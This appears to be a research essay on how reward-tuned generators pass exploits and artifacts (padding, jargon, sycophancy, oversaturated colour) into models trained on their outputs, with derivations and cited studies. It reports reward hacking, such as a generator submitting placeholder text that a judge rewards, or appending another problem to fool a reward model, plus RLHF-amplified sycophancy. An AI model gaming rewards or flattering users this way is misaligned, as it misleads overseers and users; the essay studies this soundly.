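# How a reward-optimized generator passes its exploits into models trained on its outputs

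## From a learned reward to another model's training data

Developers of AI systems often train one model on synthetic data, which is text, code or images produced by another model, the generator. The generator has usually been tuned to produce outputs that score highly, often according to a separate model trained to predict what people prefer. These learned scores measure quality imperfectly, so a tuned generator's outputs have some features because they are good and others only because they score well. Both kinds enter the next model's training data. It is an open research question whether the features that score well without being good carry over to the next model, what it learns from them, and whether they do any harm there.

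Training a model on another model's outputs is common. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, says the developers made their fine-tuning data mainly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, which supplied both the tasks and the step-by-step solutions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar process in the family that includes DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its developers used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train separate experts for domains such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model to match those experts. A quirk that some reward encouraged in a DeepSeek expert could in principle reach K2-Horizon through two rounds of imitation.

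### From comparisons to a score

The classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model that can only continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the recipe into three steps: teach the model to answer questions, fit a reward model to people's preferences, and optimize the language model against that reward model. The first step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers show the model prompts with good answers and adjust it to make each token of the answer (a word or part of a word) more probable given the text before it. SFT is also the usual way to train a second model on the first one's outputs.

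Then people compare answers. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert illustrates this with a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. The other mentions light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator picks the better answer. Both answers and the annotator's choice become one training example, which normally doesn't include the reasons for the choice.

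A reward model turns many such verdicts into a score. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. To fit it, developers borrow a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength $p$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing $p = e^{r}$ gives

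$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Training minimizes $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 3 can't be interpreted without another score to compare it to.

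The formula has no term for why one answer was preferred over another. Suppose the better answers in the comparisons also happened to be longer. A reward model that rewards length will then predict the preferences fairly well, and the loss will do little to make it reward clarity instead. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among the known biases of preference data.

### Tuning against the score

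In reinforcement learning, the generator writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the generator, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before tuning, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two have drifted apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. With too little restraint the generator can slide into repeated text or switch languages mid-answer while its score keeps rising. The penalty limits how far the generator can chase a bad score, but it does nothing to correct the score.

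Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Its inventors solved the objective on paper (the best generator is the old one, reweighted by reward) and then read the solution backwards. The reward of an answer equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that cancels whenever two answers to the same prompt meet. Putting that into the Bradley-Terry formula yields a loss that developers can minimize directly on the comparison pairs:

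$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO still learns a reward, but it represents that reward in the generator instead of in a separate model. So there is no particular reason to expect DPO to avoid the biases in the comparisons it trains on.

Best-of-n selection does not change the generator's weights. Developers sample n answers to a prompt, score them and keep the best one. Fine-tuning a model on the selected answers is called rejection sampling, and it typically uses 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. Because the scores determine which answers are kept, even an untuned generator can produce training data shaped by the reward. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, keeping the best answer to each prompt represents every prompt once. Keeping the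 five best answers overall includes two answers to one prompt and none to another, which skews the data toward easy prompts.

The verdicts can also come from AI judges or from programs, such as unit tests and answer checkers for mathematics. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares both with human feedback. With an AI judge, the target becomes one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. Programs are more objective but narrow, since they check the final answer and ignore how the generator reached it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy with little bias, while synthetic preference data has little noise and a lot of bias. Bias is probably worse than noise for models trained downstream, because noise tends to average out over a large dataset, while a bias points the same way in many examples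 and so can be learned.

### Who learns from the outputs

Before the outputs become training data, someone filters out wrong answers, duplicates, broken formatting or anything below some score. The K2-Horizon developers, for instance, replayed only the correct solutions during the decay phase, the part of training when the updates shrink. A second model then trains on the remaining outputs, and how it might go wrong depends a lot on what kind of model it is.

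The model trained on a generator's outputs is most often a student that imitates the generator. For instruction data, Lambert judges that synthetic generation "has largely won", because strong models now write better answers than most people can at scale. Volume is another reason to use synthetic data. Alpaca, an early synthetic dataset from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million training tokens. OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has about 10 billion tokens, far more than a team of human writers could plausibly supply.

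Text-to-image generators look like an ideal source of training data for image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures, because the prompt supplies the label. A prompt for a heron produces a picture already labeled "heron", and it can be reused any number of times. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) tested this approach on 200 of the object classes in ImageNet, a standard image collection, using publicly available generators. It advises developers of new generators to put diversity ahead of surface realism and to stop optimizing mainly for aesthetic appeal.

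The downstream model can also be another reward model. Developers train reward models on AI judgments because they are cheaper than human ones. Lambert puts one human preference judgment at a dollar or more, and one from a strong AI model at less than a cent. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained a reward model for mathematical reasoning on synthetic verification data, without ground-truth answers. On competition problems, reinforcement learning with this reward model beat reinforcement learning with true answers. In some runs, however, the generator exploited the reward model, for example by appending a different problem to its solution. The reward model then graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. A flaw in a reward model spreads to more models than a flaw in a student, because developers then tune another generator against the reward model.

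### Four findings that meet here

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward (the score used in training) without raising the true reward (the quality the developers wanted). *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a clear case. The researchers were training a generator to propose scientific ideas, and a model judge compared each proposal with the abstract of a real paper. The generator learned to submit placeholders like "your detailed explanation here". The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract, found that it matched, and gave full reward. Average reward stayed near zero for about six epochs (passes through the data), then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by the eleventh. The researchers discovered this by reading the top-scoring samples. Submitting such placeholders is an exploit, a strategy for getting reward without doing the task. Most products of reward tuning are milder,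 such as extra length or a flattering tone. Any feature that spreads because the proxy overvalues it is called an artifact.

Shortcut learning concerns the model trained on the generator's outputs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. One of its examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Tests on more scans from the same hospitals could not have exposed the problem, because the token was just as informative in those.

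Model collapse can occur when models train on the outputs of earlier models, generation after generation. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe an early stage in which rare cases vanish and a late stage in which the outputs bear little resemblance to the original data. Sampling alone can remove rare cases. If a phrase occurs in one sentence out of 10,000 and the next model trains on 1,000 generated sentences, there is about a 90% chance that none of them contains the phrase. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight different definitions of collapse across 28 papers. They take the loss of rare cases seriously but argue that the catastrophic forecasts rely on unrealistic set-ups in which developers discard all earlier data each round. Sampling and fitting errors are enough to cause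 collapse without a reward, so a narrow or degraded student is not by itself evidence that the reward had an effect.

Distillation deliberately trains one model to match another. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) aims to replace an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, with a single network that takes less compute to run. The student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities. If the teacher gives a photograph 90% cat, 9% dog and 1% truck, the student also learns that cats look more like dogs than like trucks. For language models, the term has broadened to cover any training on a stronger model's outputs. In an on-policy form, used for DeepSeek-V4, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. In every form, the student lowers its loss by matching the teacher, including any artifacts in the teacher's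 behavior.

### The argument in four premises

Put side by side, these findings suggest that reward hacking in one model could become a defect in the next. The argument has four premises:

1. Reward tuning adds artifacts to the generator's outputs.
2. Those artifacts survive selection into the dataset.
3. The downstream model learns them.
4. What it learns misleads it where people use it.

Each of the four premises can fail while the other three hold. For example, tuning may not be what added the artifact. Plenty of human writing is long-winded, and a generator may have been long-winded before it was tuned, in which case the student model's wordiness doesn't come from the reward. The reward may also be right, for example if people do want bulleted lists. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the same generator before and after tuning.

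Whether an exploit reaches the new model's training data depends on how developers filter the generator's outputs. An attentive reader would catch blank answers, and a unit test will reject code that fails it. But a correctness check doesn't measure style, so it will accept a correct solution padded to three times its natural length. If developers filter with the same reward model they used for tuning, the filter will favor the exploits that model rewards. Some traits may be undetectable by any filter. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) recounts experiments on "subliminal learning" in which a teacher model's preference for owls passed to a student through data unrelated to owls, provided both had started from the same base model.

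Whether the downstream model learns a surviving artifact depends on its training objective. A student trained to imitate the outputs will probably learn any frequent artifact. A feature that every class shares doesn't help a classifier predict the label. For example, glossy light is uninformative if the generated herons and trucks all have it. For a reward model, the artifact matters when it is more common among the chosen answers than the rejected ones, or the reverse.

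Even when a model learns an artifact, the harm may be small. A student model that writes at tedious length can still be correct, and the X-ray classifier would have kept working tolerably in the hospitals that supplied its training data. The harm comes when the feature stops predicting what it used to predict. An experiment on the whole chain would therefore hold the prompts, the filter and the downstream model fixed, vary only whether the generator had gone through reward tuning, and test the resulting model on data from a different source.

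## What counts as a reward-hacking artifact

To count artifacts in the generator's outputs, researchers need a way to test for them. A feature is an artifact if it became more common because the proxy reward overvalues it. A single output can't show either the increase or its cause. A compliment at the start of an answer reads the same whether the generator learned it from advice columns or from a reward model that gives extra points for compliments.

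### Before and after tuning

To check whether reward tuning made a feature more common, a researcher compares the tuned model with the checkpoint (the saved weights) from just before tuning. The researcher runs both on the same prompts with the same sampling settings and counts how often the feature appears. If 20% of answers open with a compliment before tuning and 21% after, the habit is a quirk of the base model. If the rate goes from 2% to 21%, something in the tuning raised it.

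The choice of the earlier checkpoint matters a lot because a model that can only continue text writes very differently from a chat assistant. Comparing it with the finished model would make the effects of supervised fine-tuning look like effects of the reward. Even a checkpoint taken after supervised fine-tuning may contain artifacts of another model's reward. The K2-Horizon developers generated most of their fine-tuning data with other companies' tuned models, so a quirk that appeared before their own reward tuning could still come from another company's reward tuning.

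A rise also doesn't prove that the reward caused it. Some reinforcement learning algorithms favor longer or shorter answers because of how they average the loss over tokens, and the tuning prompts may call for a different style. A better test is to start several runs from the same checkpoint and change only the reward. If the compliments appear under one reward but not another, the reward is the likely cause.

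### How a small bonus multiplies

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, the one behind DPO, and it gives the size of the effect. Take one prompt, let $p_0(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ before tuning and $p(y)$ its probability after, and write $J(p)$ for the objective. Now define a new distribution by reweighting the old one:

$$p^*(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

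Solving this for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$, and putting that back into the objective leaves

$$J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. So the best generator is $p^*$, the old generator tilted toward reward.

Suppose the reward model adds a bonus $\delta$ to every answer with some feature, and that answers with and without the feature otherwise score alike. If the feature's rate was $q_0$ before tuning, its new rate $q$ satisfies

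$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\,e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

The bonus multiplies the feature's odds by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. A feature that appears in 1% of answers has odds of 1 to 99. With $\delta/\beta=3$, the odds grow about twentyfold and the rate rises to about 17%. The rate rises to 2.7% with $\delta/\beta=1$ and to 60% with $\delta/\beta=5$.

A very small bonus can produce such a rise. At $\beta=0.1$, a ratio of 3 needs a bonus of only 0.3 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer with a 0.3-point lead wins 57% of comparisons, which someone checking the reward model on 100 pairs could easily mistake for chance. Real training runs stop short of the exact optimum, so these numbers describe the direction of tuning rather than the result of a given run.

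Best-of-n selection can make a feature at most n times as common. If an answer with the feature always beats one without it, the winning answer has the feature whenever at least one of the n samples does. For a feature that appears in 1% of samples, the probability of this is $1-0.99^{16}$, or about 15%, with 16 samples and about 26% with 30. A feature with only a slight advantage gains less.

The tilt multiplies existing probabilities, so it can't create a feature whose probability is zero, but it can amplify one that is too rare to notice. An exploit that starts at one answer in a million and doubles its odds with each round of updates makes up about 0.1% of answers after ten rounds and half after twenty. The placeholder exploit in *Debate as Reward* fits this pattern, with a long flat stretch before the climb. That doesn't prove the exploit was growing during the flat stretch, but a flat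 reward curve is poor evidence that no exploit is spreading.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the broader pattern in 2022 and called it overoptimization. As they optimized harder against a proxy reward, the true score rose and then fell. Their curves measure the total effect on the true score, while the odds formula tracks one feature at a time.

### When tuning makes a generator more sycophantic

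Sycophancy, in the narrow sense of agreeing with a user's false belief, is the artifact with the most developed theory. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, drop the assumption that agreeing and correcting answers otherwise score alike. For one prompt, let $q_0$ be the probability that the untuned generator agrees with the mistake. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ its average over correcting ones. At the optimum, the probability of agreement changes by

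$$q-q_0=\frac{q_0(1-q_0)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}.$$

So tuning makes agreement more likely exactly when $m_1>m_0$. Sycophancy rises over a set of prompts when the average change in the probability of agreement is positive. If a generator almost always corrects the user, the factor $q_0(1-q_0)$ is close to zero, so the reward has little agreement to amplify.

When tuning is gentle, agreement grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under stronger tuning, the best-scoring answers matter more than the average, which can reverse the result. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0, while 99% of agreeing answers score −1 and the other 1% score 6. Agreeing answers then have the lower mean. With $\beta=10$, the odds of agreement shrink slightly, by a factor of 0.91. With $\beta=1$, the few answers that score 6 dominate the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, so the odds grow by a factor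 of 4.4, and a developer who checks only average scores would miss this.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the people who made the comparisons. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer can create it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences, agreeing answers get the higher mean reward exactly when their average log-odds of being preferred in those pairs is positive. They can be preferred in most pairs and still get the lower mean reward. For example, if the agreeing answer has a 55% chance of being preferred in nine pairs out of ten but only a 5% chance in the tenth, the average log-odds is negative, so correcting answers get the higher mean reward.

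The researchers tested how often public reward models score agreement with a mistaken user above correction. They took factual questions and added a user message that was wrong about the answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorse the mistake and 64 that correct it, and the reward models scored all 128. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer than when the user suggested a wrong answer at the start.

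They then tested whether the tilt predicts behavior, using best-of-n selection on an instruction-tuned model. As n grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since the reward scores predicted both changes.

A checkpoint tuned by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic across the full set of prompts than the checkpoint before tuning, even though the reward favored correction on most of them. This is possible because large increases in sycophancy on a minority of prompts can outweigh small decreases on the rest. But the comparison has no second run with a different reward, so it is stronger evidence that sycophancy rose than that the reward caused the rise.

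### Features that rise without a bonus

A feature can also spread when the reward gives it no bonus at all. Suppose a generator's correct proofs happen to begin with "Let" more often than its incorrect ones, and a program rewards only the correct final answer. Tuning will make correct proofs more common, and "Let" will become more common with them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call such features hitchhikers. They derive a formula for the change in any trait over one training update:

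$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s).$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, $T$ is the average of $s$ over the generator's answers, and $\omega$ is an answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. A trait spreads if the answers that show it gain probability. The equation is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which describes how the average of a trait changes between generations. A second term appears when $s$ measures something inside the network, because the same answer can then score differently after an update. That term is zero for features of the text itself.

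The toy experiment in the same paper has 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. The reward depends only on a hidden quality, and the researchers varied how strongly an unrelated yes-or-no trait correlated with that quality. The trait became more common during training when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, although the reward function was the same in every run. When no answer had the trait at the start, it stayed absent.

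The researchers also tried the formula on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model solved multiple-choice arithmetic problems, and each prompt included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness, and the suggestion was right in 10% to 90% of training problems, depending on the run. On 512 separate questions, each shown with two different wrong suggestions, the researchers measured how much a wrong suggestion shifted the model's answers toward it. The formula's running total closely matched the measured change. It would match equally well for an artifact, though, because the covariance doesn't depend on why the answers with the trait gained probability.

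Telling an artifact from a hitchhiker therefore requires adding the feature to an answer, changing nothing else, and scoring the answer again. If the score goes up but the answer is no better, the reward overvalues the feature. Adding "Let" to the start of a wrong proof doesn't raise its score from an answer checker, so "Let" is a hitchhiker.

Soubki and colleagues introduce hitchhiking with the example of the long-tailed widowbird, whose males have tail feathers about half a meter long. In a 1982 experiment, Andersson trimmed some males' tails and glued the feathers onto others. The males with lengthened tails mated more successfully, and those with shortened tails held their territories just as long as the rest. This experiment is an edit test, which the tail passes. If the females' choice is the proxy and the bird's fitness is the goal, a long tail looks more like an artifact than a hitchhiker.

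The distinction between artifacts and hitchhikers matters for fixing the generator, because correcting the reward model removes the reason for an artifact to spread, but a hitchhiker can spread even under a perfectly accurate reward. The distinction may not matter for a downstream model, which can learn either kind of feature from the data.

Researchers are now trying to measure these causes directly. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Apollo Research with collaborators from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper tests the framework across several reinforcement learning pipelines. The Price equation gives the total change in a trait, while Trait Selection Decomposition addresses which pressures produced that change. The definition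 of an artifact is causal, so applying it requires knowing those pressures. The paper focuses on misaligned traits, but the question of which pressures are responsible also applies to padding and flattery.

### Styles that people want

Some features that spread because the reward favors them aren't artifacts, because people like them too. To tell these features from artifacts, researchers can run the edit test on people as well as on the reward model and compare the results.

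Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature. They then had it rewrite each result back, so that both versions in a pair would share any marks the rewriting left. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. Four open reward models scored the same pairs, and three commercial language models judged them.

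Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For the reward models, the conflict rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists. A generator that learns from these reward models to write "hemodynamic homeostasis" for "healthy blood pressure" is therefore picking up an artifact. The reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, but people mostly chose it too, so a generator that learns to write more lists may be learning something people want, at least for short questions like the ones in this experiment.

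The researchers also suggest that reward models turn weak patterns in their training data into strong rules of thumb. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. On the edited pairs, averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and at −0.12 with people's choices.

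Even the original tilt toward jargon would be enough to make it much more common after tuning. A 54.4% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 0.18 points under Bradley-Terry. If a reward model learned only that lead, tuning at $\beta=0.1$ would raise the share of answers with jargon from 1% to nearly 6%. This assumes that jargon caused the wins, but answers with jargon in the original data may also have been more expert.

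The experiment shows that reward models overvalue certain features, but it doesn't tune a generator against those models, so the rise remains a prediction. The edited answers make the feature unusually obvious, which may have put people off more than the same jargon would in ordinary writing. A reward model can also have broader biases that five separate edits would miss, such as favoring the overall style of a particular generator.

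Flattery shows a deeper problem with using people's quick choices as the standard, which is that those choices are themselves only a proxy for the true reward. The four reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, while the commercial judges chose them about 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people. By that standard, only the judges overvalue flattery. But Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to human preferences themselves, and a reward model that copied those preferences perfectly would pass the comparison while still making false answers more common. Where a false belief is involved, the test should be whether the answer is true. There is no such independent check for a bulleted list, so the majority's taste is probably the best standard available.

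### Saturated colors and extra limbs

Image researchers use "artifact" for any visible defect, such as a hand with six fingers, but many of those defects aren't artifacts in the causal sense. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) give examples of both kinds in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, because they tuned the same generator, Janus-Pro, separately under different rewards.

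When the reward was HPS, a model trained to predict which images people prefer, the generator drifted toward vivid backgrounds and oversaturated color. Its HPS and aesthetic scores rose while its images matched the prompts less well. Grounding DINO, an object detector, and ORM, a fine-tuned multimodal model, were used to reward images for fitting their prompts. With these rewards, the generator made simpler scenes with the object in the center, and its aesthetic scores fell. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave more balanced scores, but the images remained oversaturated.

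The oversaturated color is a good example of an artifact because the starting model and the tuning prompts were the same in every run, and the color appeared when HPS was part of the reward. The centered objects similarly appeared with the two rewards for matching the prompt. These descriptions come from inspecting images, with no reported counts of how often each style appeared, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

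The structural defects are harder to classify. Under all four reward settings, the generator produced defects such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues treat these defects as a universal form of reward hacking. They assembled 202 pairs of images, one sound and one defective, and checked which image each of eight existing reward models scored higher. With ties counted as half correct, HPS had an accuracy of 53%, close to chance. Grounding DINO scored the sound image higher in 46 of the 59 pairs where its scores differed, but it tied on the other 143, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. ImageReward, another model of human preferences, had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

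These results show that the rewards mostly don't account for structure. They don't show that the rewards overvalue broken limbs or that tuning made broken limbs more common. The researchers built a separate detector for structural defects, and its scores didn't improve meaningfully during training under any of the existing rewards, as one would expect if the base model already drew bad hands and no reward corrected them. On the WISE benchmark, the realism rating rose with tuning, from 0.355 for the untuned generator to between 0.41 and 0.48 under the four settings. So most of these defects seem to be inherited flaws that the rewards don't penalize.

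There may be exceptions. Two of the eight reward models scored the defective image higher in most of the 202 pairs. MANIQA, which rates image quality, did so in 122 pairs, and Aesthetic Score did so in 118. None of the four training runs used either model as a reward. Tuning a generator against one of them could plausibly make defects more common, and those defects would then be both visual artifacts and reward-hacking artifacts.

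Some blemishes come from the decoder or the sampling settings rather than from the reward or the generator's training. Many image generators produce a compressed code, which a separate decoder turns into pixels, and the decoder can smear small text or faces on its own. To test for this, a researcher can compress real photographs, decode them and look for the same blemish. If it appears, the decoder is responsible, since the generator wasn't used. In text, a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, can produce garbled words, and a length limit can cut off endings. Changing those settings while keeping the weights fixed will show whether the flaw depends on the settings. Both checks take much less compute than a second tuning run, so it makes sense to run them first.

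### Features added and kinds of output lost

Coverage loss, or lost variety, often appears alongside artifacts but is not one itself, because artifacts are visible in individual outputs. With coverage loss, some kinds of output are missing from the whole collection, and every remaining output can look normal. For example, a set of 10,000 bird pictures with no owls has lost coverage even if each picture is excellent.

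The tilting formula helps to distinguish an artifact from coverage loss. A bonus for one feature reduces the probability of every output without it by the same proportion. When a 1% feature grows to 17%, the outputs without it shrink from 99% to 83% of the total. A rare kind of output that lacks the feature would fall from 0.5% to about 0.42%, so a bonus of that size doesn't wipe it out. To test for coverage loss, a researcher can set aside the outputs that have the feature and compare the mix of the rest before and after tuning. If the mix is the same, the artifact explains the whole change. If a rare kind has vanished from the rest, something other than the artifact has also changed the outputs.

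One reward can have both effects. An object detector finds a single centered object more easily than one in a crowded street. A reward based on the detector therefore gives higher scores to centered objects, which are visible in each picture, and lower scores to crowded streets, which may then disappear from the collection. Hong and colleagues report simpler compositions and reduced diversity under the rewards for matching the prompt.

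## When an artifact becomes a spurious feature

A generator's outputs can contain artifacts such as padding and oversaturated color. Whether these artifacts mislead a model trained on those outputs depends on what they correlate with in the training data.

### Information that holds only in training

A spurious feature predicts the target, such as a class label or a person's preference, in the training data but not, or not equally, where people use the model. For an artifact $A$ and a yes-or-no target $Y$, the information is in one ratio:

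$$\Lambda=\frac{P(A\mid Y=1)}{P(A\mid Y=0)},\qquad \text{odds}(Y=1\mid A)=\Lambda\times\text{odds}(Y=1).$$

If $\Lambda=1$, seeing the artifact changes nothing. If $\Lambda$ is far from 1 and has the same value in training and in use, relying on the artifact works, even if it looks silly. The artifact is spurious when $\Lambda$ differs between training and use.

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, define the problem similarly, using clinical notes as an example. Hospitals direct patients with certain conditions to particular caregivers, and each caregiver has a writing style. A classifier that predicts conditions from notes can learn to treat the style as a sign of the condition, and it then does badly at a hospital that assigns patients differently. In their definition, only how often each style accompanies each condition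 can change between training and use, and the classifier with the best worst-case accuracy ignores style. A generator that writes most of the examples of one class is like a caregiver who sees most of the patients with one condition.

### Copied habits and learned shortcuts

An imitating student learns an artifact even when the artifact predicts nothing. Suppose 21% of a teacher's answers open with a compliment. A student that opens with a compliment at rate $q$ has an average loss on that choice of $-0.21\log q-0.79\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q=0.21$, so the student copies the habit at roughly the teacher's rate. A researcher can detect the copied habit just by counting compliments.

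A model has learned a shortcut when its judgment depends on the artifact. A reward model that scores an answer higher because of the compliment has learned a shortcut, even if it never writes compliments itself. Counting artifacts won't reveal this, so detecting it requires applying the edit test from the previous section to the downstream model, changing only the artifact in the input and checking whether the output changes.

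A student can both reproduce an artifact and use it as a spurious feature, because its input includes the words it has already written. If the teacher's answers that open with a compliment usually go on to agree with the user, the student may learn that agreement follows a compliment. A researcher can check this by forcing the same student to start its answer with and without the compliment and comparing what comes next.

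### When the artifact is in every class, or only one

If generated herons and trucks share the same glossy light, that light has $\Lambda=1$ and can't by itself help a classifier tell them apart. A classifier trained only on synthetic images is roughly in this situation, though it can still fail on photographs for other reasons, such as a lack of variety in its training images.

The opposite case is a dataset in which only one class is synthetic. Suppose a developer building a scam email filter has plenty of ordinary emails but few scams, so a generator writes all the scams. If 60% of the generated scams and 1% of the ordinary emails open with the same polite formula, $\Lambda$ is 60. With equal numbers of scams and ordinary emails, 98% of the emails that open with the formula are scams.

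Whether the formula is spurious depends on who writes the scams the filter will be used on and what the developer wants it to detect. The formula remains a good cue if real scammers use the same generator, but it is nearly useless if they write their own emails. If the developer wants to detect AI-written mail, the formula is part of what the filter should detect. The training data is identical in all three cases, so inspecting it cannot show whether the formula is spurious.

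### Filling a rare class with synthetic examples

More often, developers have some real examples of a rare class and generate the rest. Suppose they have 900 real negatives and 100 real positives, and the artifact appears in 1% of each. They add 800 synthetic positives to balance the classes, and 60% of those contain the artifact.

| | With the artifact | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Real negatives | 9 | 891 |
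| Real positives | 1 | 99 |
| Synthetic positives | 480 | 320 |

In training, 98% of the items with the artifact (481 of 490) are positive, compared with 10% in use, where all the items are real.

Part of this jump comes from balancing the classes. If the synthetic positives had shown the artifact at the real rate of 1%, half the training items with it would have been positive, the same share as among items without it. The artifact's higher rate in the synthetic positives accounts for the rest of the rise, from 50% to 98%. Only 32% of training items without the artifact are positive, so its absence also becomes evidence for the negative class.

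Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem. A classifier that predicts "positive" exactly when the artifact is present catches 53% of the positives on held-out data with the same mix of real and synthetic items, but only 1% on real data. Yet its overall accuracy is higher on real data, 89% compared with 76%, because most real items are negative and it labels nearly all of them correctly.

The same arithmetic works for any difference between real and synthetic positives. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of item $x$ among real positives and $g(x)$ its probability among synthetic ones. In this example,

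$$\text{odds}_{\text{train}}(x)=\text{odds}_{\text{real}}(x)\times 9\times\left(\frac19+\frac89\cdot\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}\right).$$

The developers would get the same factor of 9 by counting each real positive nine times. The factor in brackets is a distortion that disappears only if the synthetic positives have the same distribution as the real ones. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) proves a general result of this kind. It concludes that developers can get everything recoverable from such data by weighting the classes or moving the decision threshold instead. It also concludes that no single adjustment of the scores removes the distortion.

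That conclusion seems too strong for generators trained on a large outside collection. The argument compares whole distributions, but the developers have only 100 real positives, and a network trained on each of them nine times may memorize them. A generator could add useful variety that those 100 examples lack, though it would also add its artifacts.

Balancing the data more carefully doesn't necessarily help. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) considers a collection of bird photographs in which most landbirds are on land and most waterbirds are on water. Suppose there are 100 of each bird, with 95 on the usual background. Adding 90 synthetic landbirds on water and 90 synthetic waterbirds on land makes every combination of bird and background equally common. The background alone no longer predicts the class, and neither does the generator's fingerprint alone, since half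 the synthetic images are in each class. But the two together still do, because every synthetic bird on water is a landbird and every synthetic bird on land is a waterbird.

Together, though, they predict it very well. All 90 water images with the fingerprint show landbirds, while 95 of the 100 water images without it show waterbirds. A classifier that learns this combination will treat water in any real photograph as a sign of a waterbird, which is the shortcut the synthetic images were meant to remove. So an artifact that is equally common in every class can still be harmful if, within some context, it is more common in one class than in another.

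Qraitem and colleagues prove that adding synthetic images can never fully remove this kind of link. The new images don't change the mix of classes and backgrounds among the real ones, so the original bias remains for any model that can tell real from synthetic.

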